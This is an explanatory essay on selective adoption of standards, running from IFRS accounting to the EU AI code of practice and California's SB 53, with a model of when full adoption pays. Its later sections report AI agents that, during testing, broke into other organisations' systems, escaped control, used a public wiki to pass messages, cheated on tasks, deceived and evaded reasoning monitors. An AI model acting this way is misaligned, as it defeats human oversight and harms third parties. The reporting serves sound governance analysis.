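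Daske, Hail and colleagues, in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, found that capital markets benefited after countries made the standards compulsory, but only where legal enforcement was strong and companies had reasons to be transparent. Companies elsewhere adopted the same standards under the same rule about claims, but their investors saw no comparable gain.

### Serious adopters and label adopters

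Even a company that meets every accounting requirement has considerable discretion. The standards require many estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay and how long a machine will last. A company can explain these estimates in detail or in a vague paragraph that it copies from one year to the next.

Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013), in *Adopting a Label*, tried to separate companies that adopted international standards as part of a wider commitment to openness ("serious" adopters) from those that adopted them mostly in name ("label" adopters). They classified companies by looking for changes, around the time of the switch, in each company's incentives to report openly, its actual reporting, and the outside environment in which it reported. A company that starts to depend on foreign investors, for instance, has a new incentive to be open.

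They then looked at liquidity (how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price) and the cost of capital (the return investors demand for putting money into the company). On average, neither changed much when companies adopted the standards voluntarily. But when serious adopters switched, liquidity rose and the cost of capital fell, while label adopters saw no such gains. Results were similar for companies that switched because the law required it.

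Daske and colleagues caution that the standards themselves may not explain why the market responded better to serious adopters than to label adopters. Serious adopters were changing their reporting strategy in other ways at the same time, and the market may have responded to those changes instead. Either way, the label predicted little without evidence of what the company had changed, which matters for anyone judging a framework by who has signed up to it.

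The finding also shows a limit of the rule in IAS 1. The rule deals with companies that choose among the requirements, but it can't do much about companies that meet each one with as little effort as possible. An AI developer required to adopt a whole safety framework could respond in the same way, by running every test on the list but none of them thoroughly.

### The EU removes part of a standard

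Unlike a company that broke IAS 1 and hoped nobody noticed, the European Union could change the standard openly. In 2002 it required companies listed on its markets to use international standards in their group accounts from 2005. This was a great success for the IASB, but EU lawmakers had kept a safeguard, under which an international standard becomes binding in the EU only after the European Commission endorses it.

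IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments such as loans and derivatives, caused the most trouble. Banks, especially in France, objected that it would make their results fluctuate for reasons unrelated to their business. In 2003 the French president, Jacques Chirac, wrote to the Commission to warn of the standard's effects. In November 2004 the Commission endorsed IAS 39 but left out two parts, an omission that became known as the carve-out.

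The first concerned an option to record almost any financial asset or debt at its current market value. Banking supervisors feared that banks would use it where no reliable market price existed. Perversely, a bank could also report a gain when investors began to doubt that it would repay its debts, because the market value of those debts would fall. The IASB narrowed the option in 2005, and the Commission then accepted the new version.

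The second concerned hedge accounting, which lets a company match the gains and losses on a derivative with those on the item the derivative protects. Banks hold large sums in current accounts that customers could withdraw at any time but mostly leave alone. Many banks use derivatives to manage the interest rate risk on those deposits and wanted accounting rules that reflected this. IAS 39 did not allow it in the form they wanted, so the Commission removed the provisions that prevented it. This part of the carve-out is still in force, although few banks use it.

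The carve-out does fairly well on the four questions for telling tailoring from cherry-picking. The Commission disclosed what it had removed and why, and anyone could check the missing paragraphs. The board's decision to rewrite the first part suggests the objection to it had merit. But the Commission removed the hedge accounting provisions because powerful banks objected to them, and a small company with an equally good argument would probably have been much less likely to get such relief.

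The carve-out created two standards with almost the same name. Companies in the EU report under "IFRS as adopted by the EU". Those that don't use the carve-out can normally claim compliance with full IFRS as well, but banks that use it cannot, so the rule in IAS 1 still holds. An expert can tell from the longer label that something may be different, but an ordinary reader could easily miss it.

The distinction had some practical consequences in the United States. In 2007 the SEC agreed to accept foreign companies' international accounts without the expensive step of recalculating the main figures under American rules, but only if the accounts followed the standards as the IASB had issued them and the auditor confirmed this. Banks that used the EU's version got a short transition period, in which they had to show how their figures differed from those under full IFRS. The IASB could not have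 imposed this penalty itself, whereas the SEC could because it controlled access to a market the banks wanted.

### What it takes to make full adoption pay

A calculation with invented figures shows why a declaration and a rule can have such different effects. A framework has four clauses, which place burdens of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on an adopter. Their benefits to the adopter, excluding any effect on its reputation, are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The label, which is the right to claim the framework, is worth 12.

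| Choice | Benefits of the clauses | Costs of the clauses | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two clauses, with the label | 4 | 3 | 12 | 13 |
| All four clauses, with the label | 6 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| First two clauses, without the label | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Partial adoption is the best option by 10, which is the net amount the adopter saves by dropping the two expensive clauses. If the framework's sponsors declare it indivisible but do nothing else, these figures and the adopter's choice stay the same.

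Now suppose that an adopter loses the label if someone detects that it has left clauses out. If the chance of detection is p, partial adoption is worth 13 − 12p on average. Full adoption is still worth 3, so it becomes the better choice only when

13 − 12p < 3, or p > 10/12.

Detection has to be more than 83% likely, which is demanding for any framework that relies on outsiders reading published documents. If an adopter that is caught also pays a penalty of 12, partial adoption is worth 13 − 24p, and full adoption wins once p exceeds 10/24, about 42%. In general, full adoption beats partial adoption when

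p × (value of the label + penalty) > net saving from the dropped clauses.

The formula helps explain the UN goals. Neglect of a goal is easy to detect, at least at the level of the 17 headings, and the UN's own committee publishes the counts. But a government that neglects a goal can still claim the framework and faces no penalty. Better monitoring would do little unless it led to something governments wanted to avoid, such as bad publicity at home. In accounting, a company can lose its right to the label, and auditors and regulators make detection more likely.

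Stricter enforcement can also drive adopters away. If the label is worth only 6, partial adoption is worth 7, full adoption is worth −3, and doing without the label is worth 1, so no level of enforcement will make this adopter accept all four clauses. With the penalty of 12, partial adoption is worth 7 − 18p, so the adopter gives up the label once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. The label then becomes more accurate, but the adopter does no more than before. Full adoption is worthwhile only if the label is worth more than the 10 that the adopter would save by adopting only in part.

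Treating every omission alike also discourages partial compliance. An adopter that can't carry out the fourth clause might still carry out the third. With the label worth 12, doing so would leave it with 10 before any punishment, compared with 13 if it dropped both clauses. If it would lose the label in either case and is equally likely to be caught, it has no reason to keep the third clause. A penalty that grew with the number or importance of the missing clauses would reduce this problem, but someone would have to decide how serious each omission was.

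A separate, honest label for partial adopters also has a drawback. Suppose the label is worth v. An adopter that carries out the first two clauses and claims only those gets 1 + v, which is more than the 3 from full adoption if v is greater than 2. The public gets more accurate information, but some organisations that would have adopted the whole framework will now adopt only part of it. Whoever runs a framework has to weigh that loss against the benefit of keeping reluctant adopters involved, as the EU did when it let companies sign single chapters of its AI code of practice.

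## The EU code of practice: signing one chapter of three

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters, and a company may sign some and skip others. It loses the code's benefits only for the chapters it skips, but the legal duties behind all three still apply to it. xAI is the only company the European Commission lists as a partial signatory. The Commission began enforcing the law in August 2026, and the first companies it publicly named as having been questioned were OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code.

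### The law and the code

The AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) in the EU. Each provider must document its models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control among the dangers they must address. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the providers, could not enforce them for another year.

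The Act states the duties in general terms. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code to give providers a concrete way to meet them. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and signing is voluntary. The table draws on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Chapter | Providers it concerns | What it contains | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All | A form for documenting models | Did not sign |
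| Copyright | All | Practical steps for a copyright policy | Did not sign |
| Safety and security | The few with the most advanced models | Practices for managing severe risks | Signed |

The code allows a company without such an advanced model to skip the safety chapter, because the duties behind it don't apply. The company may still sign the chapter if it specifies which of its models the chapter will cover. xAI's choice is different because the two chapters it left out concern every provider.

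### Who signed and who refused

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes what the company thought of the rest. It complained of requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

xAI was open about its choice, and the Commission records it next to the list of signatories. Its reasons are less convincing. Testing a dangerous model and perhaps holding it back can slow a developer far more than filling in a documentation form, so concern for innovation doesn't explain why xAI accepted the safety chapter and left out the transparency one. The objection to the copyright provisions at least concerns a chapter that xAI left out. But its statement named no particular provision, and Google and OpenAI, which also train on web content, signed the same chapter.

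The safety chapter was not obviously an easy choice for xAI either, because it requires more than the company's own framework. That framework, published the following month, committed xAI to very little that would reduce risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one commitment in the chapter, explains that a provider must decide who oversees severe risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives assurance that it is working. The provider must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Still, the safety duties in the Act would have applied to xAI even if it had not signed.

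Meta refused to sign any of the code. Shah reports that Meta said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures going far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta doesn't claim to follow the code, so its refusal isn't selective adoption. If the code does go beyond the Act, refusing is also reasonable, because a company can intend to obey the law without promising to do more. But Meta could have signed any chapter that stayed within the Act's scope, so this objection justifies refusing the whole code only if all three chapters go beyond it.

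The complaint about uncertainty has some merit, although the Commission presents greater legal certainty as a main benefit of signing. The study of risk responsibilities, which was meant to establish how providers should interpret the commitment, appeared in October 2026, more than 15 months after the code. Companies that signed in 2025 therefore accepted some terms before their meaning was settled.

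On 9 September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies, not counting xAI, as signatories of the code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the French firms LINAGORA and Pleias, are far from building the most advanced models. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how many companies have taken on the work in the safety chapter.

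### What a company loses by opting out

Once a company has signed, the AI Office focuses on checking whether it follows the code. In its answers to questions about signing, the European Commission states that a provider that opts out of a chapter cannot rely on the code to demonstrate compliance "in that respect". The provider must then show by other adequate means that it meets the duties that chapter covers.

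According to the Commission, providers that have not signed the code must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares their measures with the code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The AI Office can therefore use the code to supervise xAI's work on safety, but has to judge the company's transparency and copyright policies in some other way.

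Opting out can still benefit a company, as copyright shows. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that signatories must publicly tell rights holders which web crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they use. They must also explain how the crawlers treat robots.txt, a file in which a website states what automated visitors may copy. The Act requires only a policy for complying with copyright law. A company that had opted out could argue that its policy was adequate without such a notice, perhaps because it trained only on licensed text. Its gap analysis would compare the code's measure with its own practice and explain why the difference didn't matter. The AI Office could reject that explanation, but it would have to base its objection on the Act, since the company had never promised to publish anything about its crawlers.

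A signatory has less room to argue. It joins a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. At the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the AI Office said providers could rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses generally let a developer count only the risk its model adds to what is already available. They are much like the clauses on rivals' models that Anthropic and OpenAI put in their own frameworks in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all signed the safety chapter.

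### Good faith and withdrawal

The Commission has also said that if a company doesn't carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office won't necessarily treat this as a breach, but will assume good faith and help the company comply. This was sensible in 2025, because providers had only three weeks between the code's publication and the start of their legal duties, and some of the security measures take much longer to install. However, the Commission set no end date for this allowance, and there is no deadline for signing, so a company that signed late could ask for the same allowance.

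Signatories may also withdraw at any time. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, eight of them were no longer on the list and one new company had joined. None of the eight is a leading developer. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed firms that had no general-purpose model. The Commission gives no reason on its page, and a reader would notice the change only by comparing older and newer versions of the list.

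A company that withdraws from the code still has its legal duties, so it gains less freedom than Anthropic did by rewriting its own pause commitment. It would go back to proving compliance in some other way. But the AI Office can't rely on a company to remain a signatory when a commitment becomes burdensome.

### A licence to cherry-pick, or a price for it

Critics of the arrangement can argue that the EU has officially approved cherry-picking. xAI announced its decision with the words "xAI supports AI safety", and it can truthfully call itself a signatory of the safety chapter while rejecting duties that protect authors and the companies that build on its models. The consequences of leaving out the other chapters are vague: a provider "may" face more requests, and nobody has defined which other means of compliance are adequate. The maximum fine for everyone is €15 million or 3% of worldwide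 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The opposite view is that the EU does penalize partial adoption. Under the accounting rule in IAS 1, a company that breaks one standard can't claim compliance with any of them. The EU withholds the benefit only for the missing chapter, so the company still has a reason to keep the chapters it can accept. If xAI had been forced to sign the whole code or nothing, it might have refused, as Meta did. The public also gets an accurate description of what xAI signed.

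The second view fits the text better, mainly because opting out doesn't remove any legal duties. Companies that opt out can also expect the AI Office to judge them against the code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from those requests that the office expects providers to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". He is a lawyer who represents model providers before the regulator, so he has seen its approach from their side. If he is right, a company that opts out still has to come close to the code's standard.

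Whether the prospect of extra scrutiny discourages companies from opting out depends on how much scrutiny the AI Office can provide. Before its powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Each extra request to a company that has opted out also gives those staff more documents to read. For a company with a large legal department, answering the requests may be a minor expense.

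### Do signatories disclose more?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers on how much they disclose about their models, found that signatories, including xAI, scored on average 11.2 points higher than five non-signatories (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney). Most of the difference came from disclosures about how models were used after release. The researchers doubted that the code had caused much of the difference, because it had appeared midway through their work and the EU could not yet impose penalties.

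A benchmark for the German public sector, *MÖVE* (2026), found a much smaller difference. Of the 39 models it covered, the 18 from signatories averaged 27.6 and the other 21 averaged 26.3. Signatories did far better on use and deployment (63.0% against 46.8%) but worse on the models' architecture and on access to them. The researchers found that signing did not bring greater openness about training data or computing costs.

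Neither comparison isolates the effect of signing. The signatories in the German study mostly sell access to their models online and need published rules for their customers anyway, while many of the non-signatories release their weights. Still, the results give no reason to expect companies that sign the transparency chapter to be more open about their training data than those that don't.

### The first requests for information

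The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler, it first used them on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. A law firm's account on Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

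The requests required one group of companies to explain how they secure their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The other group had to explain how they comply with copyright law. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

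Reports also differ on how many companies received the second kind of request. Euractiv and Mondaq give more than 30. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that in October Virkkunen spoke of about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright and training data. Her figures add up to about 30, so the earlier number was probably the total for both subjects.

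A request is the mildest of the AI Office's tools. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can also test a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before such an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments of its own. If the Commission makes those commitments binding, the provider can't withdraw from them as it can from the code.

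### Full signatories under scrutiny

Only some providers received requests. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been talking closely with some providers, and Cornelißen cites a report that most requests went to companies without such informal contact. In August and September, a company's willingness to talk to the AI Office seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it had signed.

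Signing the code and holding talks did not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from Commission pressure for long. During tests, their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's in OpenAI's case. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told the providers that it was "high time" to get their models under control, and mentioned the power to recall them. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that on 9 October Virkkunen confirmed the Commission had formally demanded information from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms.

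*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic as an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, which Constantin's outlet had not verified. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It asks developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't escape.

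The Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers argue that its research exemption applies to testing. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to punish the companies for the incidents, although both signed the safety chapter.

The AI Office also has reason to check how quickly OpenAI reports incidents. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents without undue delay. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the public confirmation. The Commission declined to say when it received the incident report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its duty.

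### xAI and Meta

Neither dpa nor TVN24 reports that Virkkunen named xAI or Meta. The AI Office may still have contacted them, because she gave only examples and the Commission has not published a list of recipients. Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it.

The best-known EU case involving xAI's technology falls under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that is separate from the code. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under that act into X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexually explicit images that users had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The investigation was still open in early December, when Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X should have assessed Grok in its yearly risk reports. None of X's three reports had listed Grok as a risk.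 X had thus narrowed the scope of a binding duty, which suggests that a company can still apply a commitment selectively after it becomes law.

Outsiders can't yet tell from the public record whether the AI Office treats partial signatories differently. xAI is the only one on record, and it could receive more questions than OpenAI because of the two chapters it didn't sign, or fewer because its agents have caused less alarm. Outsiders would need to know how many requests each company received, and about which chapters, to judge whether opting out has consequences in practice. The Commission could publish those numbers without revealing the companies' answers.

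## California's SB 53: holding developers to rules they wrote themselves

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and not mislead anyone about it. A developer can now be fined for breaking a promise in its framework. The EU wrote the legal duties behind its code of practice, but California lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain, including how much to promise.

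In February 2026 and again in September, the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded companies on their Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI denies both allegations, and neither has been tested in court.

### What the law fixes and what it leaves to the developer

The main duties fall on companies that had over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates, and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their frameworks must address catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The law covers three kinds of incident: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction,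 cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control.

| Subject | What the law fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Ten subjects it must address, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and security | Where the thresholds lie, which safeguards follow, and how firm the wording is |
| Changes | The new text and a justification, published within 30 days | What to change and when |
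| New models | A summary of the risk assessments and their results, published by the day of release | What the assessments involve |
| Internal use | Regular summaries of the risks for the state's Office of Emergency Services | The schedule, if it is reasonable and not every three months |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or compliance | How much to say beyond the required reports |

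The developer must describe "how" it approaches each of the ten subjects, but the law sets no minimum standard. For example, a developer must explain how it uses outside assessors, but the text doesn't clearly require it to use any.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a breach. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and the law doesn't specify how to count violations when a company leaves several assessments out of one report. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Gallagher compares the maximum penalty with OpenAI's valuation, then $730 billion, and concludes that it does little to deter anyone. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue.

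### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose two developers each release a model without outside testing. One had written in its framework that outside experts would test every model before release. The other had written that it "may seek external input where appropriate". Only the first has clearly failed to follow its framework. A developer's lawyers will therefore prefer the second wording, even if the engineers intend to hire outside testers.

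An episode at xAI shows that precise commitments are easier to check than vague ones. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the honesty benchmark MASK. About a week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but anyone could compare the model's result with the threshold. They couldn't have done so if xAI had promised only "appropriate levels of honesty".

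The developer also helps decide when an updated model needs a new report, because its framework must describe how it determines that a model has changed enough to require one. Google updated its Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026, and its score on a reasoning benchmark rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. Google's framework calls for evaluations after "a material increase in performance", and the jump in score certainly looks like one, but outsiders could not tell which model they were using.

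Some parts of the law discourage vague frameworks. A framework that omits one of the ten subjects isn't compliant, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for that alone. Developers must also publish a summary of assessments and results for every new model, so a company with an empty framework has to show how little it did with each release. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, including statements outside the framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

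The protections for employees may matter more. Staff who work on the risk of serious incidents can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate, and a large developer must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees can know that a test never took place, which outsiders usually can't. They can also report a catastrophic danger when the company hasn't broken a promise, so a company can't remove that protection by writing a weaker framework.

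### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of one clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires a model with that rating to have special safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

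OpenAI answered that its critics had misread the clause. It called the wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model. The company had written there that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. The company was therefore "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

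One of the two disputes here is about language. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. Gallagher reports that the writers Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. She adds that OpenAI said in the report's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. That admission suggests OpenAI knew before the release that readers would object.

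Even if OpenAI's reading were right, the other dispute, over long-range autonomy, would remain. The company has conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has elsewhere described treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, but on autonomy it seems to have assumed, despite the doubt, that the model had not crossed the threshold.

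SB 53 gives little guidance on either dispute. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The good-faith exception covers statements, so it might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but it doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the clause required, and might have to rely partly on an explanation that OpenAI published the day it released the model.

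OpenAI could have avoided the argument by first amending the clause, which the law would have allowed if it published the new text and its reasons. Read literally, the 30-day limit would have let it change the framework, release the model and publish the justification weeks later. The Midas Project similarly said that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

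### Two frameworks side by side

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal requirements. OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI needs as a signatory of the EU code.

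Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

Developers have respectable reasons to keep a voluntary safety framework separate from the one SB 53 requires. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on a legal threshold for computing power. A company may also want to try out a safety practice without risking a penalty each time it changes it. If every voluntary promise became enforceable, developers would probably make fewer of them, and the public would lose some useful commitments.

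But the arrangement also lets a company show customers its more demanding policy and the attorney general its more flexible one. If SB 53 binds the company only to the flexible policy, it can weaken the demanding one without publishing the justification that the law would otherwise require. It can also assess a model under one framework and leave readers to work out what the result means under the other.

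The February dispute would be harder to bring under OpenAI's new text. According to Nolan, the Preparedness Framework named a rating that triggered particular safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model. It makes one firm promise, not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. However, the framework sets no figure for an acceptable level, and OpenAI's own staff and leaders judge whether a model is within it. The new document appeared less than four months after the allegation, but the timing is weak evidence of motive because OpenAI also had to write something for the EU.

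The legal separation is incomplete. SB 53 covers claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so it would still cover a materially false claim by OpenAI about its Preparedness Framework. A single framework also would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. If the scaling policy had been its SB 53 framework, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification, which it did anyway.

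### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. The new complaint concerned the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the documentation for any of the three releases, and no sections corresponding to the four categories.

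OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It repeated that it was confident in its compliance, that it shares its findings in system cards (the reports published with its models), and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit the law.

The framework commits OpenAI to less than the allegation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory and thought that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand. The complaint about a missing manipulation tier is therefore weak, since OpenAI had none to assign. OpenAI also promised to publish "details of these assessments", which is not quite a promise to publish a tier.

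Other passages support the Midas Project's position. OpenAI stated that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the remaining three categories, including loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for every category when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessments it made under the framework, with the results. So OpenAI either assessed loss of control and had to publish a summary, or did not and needs to explain why an assessment was not appropriate or practicable.

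A reader can fill the gap for cyber offence. The top tier describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction, which is close to what the "critical" rating means. The gap is harder to fill for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it.

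The loss-of-control tiers rise as follows.

| Tier | Ability to do tasks | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Evades control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out |

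In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning "under adversarial conditions", which mostly meant that testers had told them to try. It thought the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the previous model.

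Whether this puts Astra in the second tier depends on how often a model must succeed to do something "reliably", and on whether its work matches an expert's. OpenAI was best placed to judge this, but it published the evidence without a conclusion. It could argue that these findings are the summary SB 53 requires, since the law accepts a summary inside a system card and prescribes no format. A court might agree, but readers still could not find out how OpenAI's scale applied to its most capable public model.

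The tier would have had limited consequences in any case. The framework does not list separate safeguards for each tier, although Forlini reports that each tier brings its own. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty for all three would be $3 million.

### The attorney general's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, neither under SB 53. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which requires the state to show harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

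The state could still, in principle, use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim that a practice is "unlawful" under the competition law, because breaking another statute can make a practice unlawful under that law. The press accounts of the suit don't report that the state has done so.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks, since SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. In this suit, the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It would take 400 such violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, so the court orders probably matter more than the penalties.

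According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the fraud allegation is that OpenAI assured the public its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He alleges that its models failed to follow instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them.

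The complaint also states that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. They could help the state show that OpenAI knew its controls were unreliable, though a court might credit the company for counting its failures and disclosing them to an investigator. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office complains that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

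OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit seemed to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. His objection about fairness has some force, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. But it doesn't answer the fraud claim, because a developer that promised strict control had more reason to be careful with its words if every developer has the problem.

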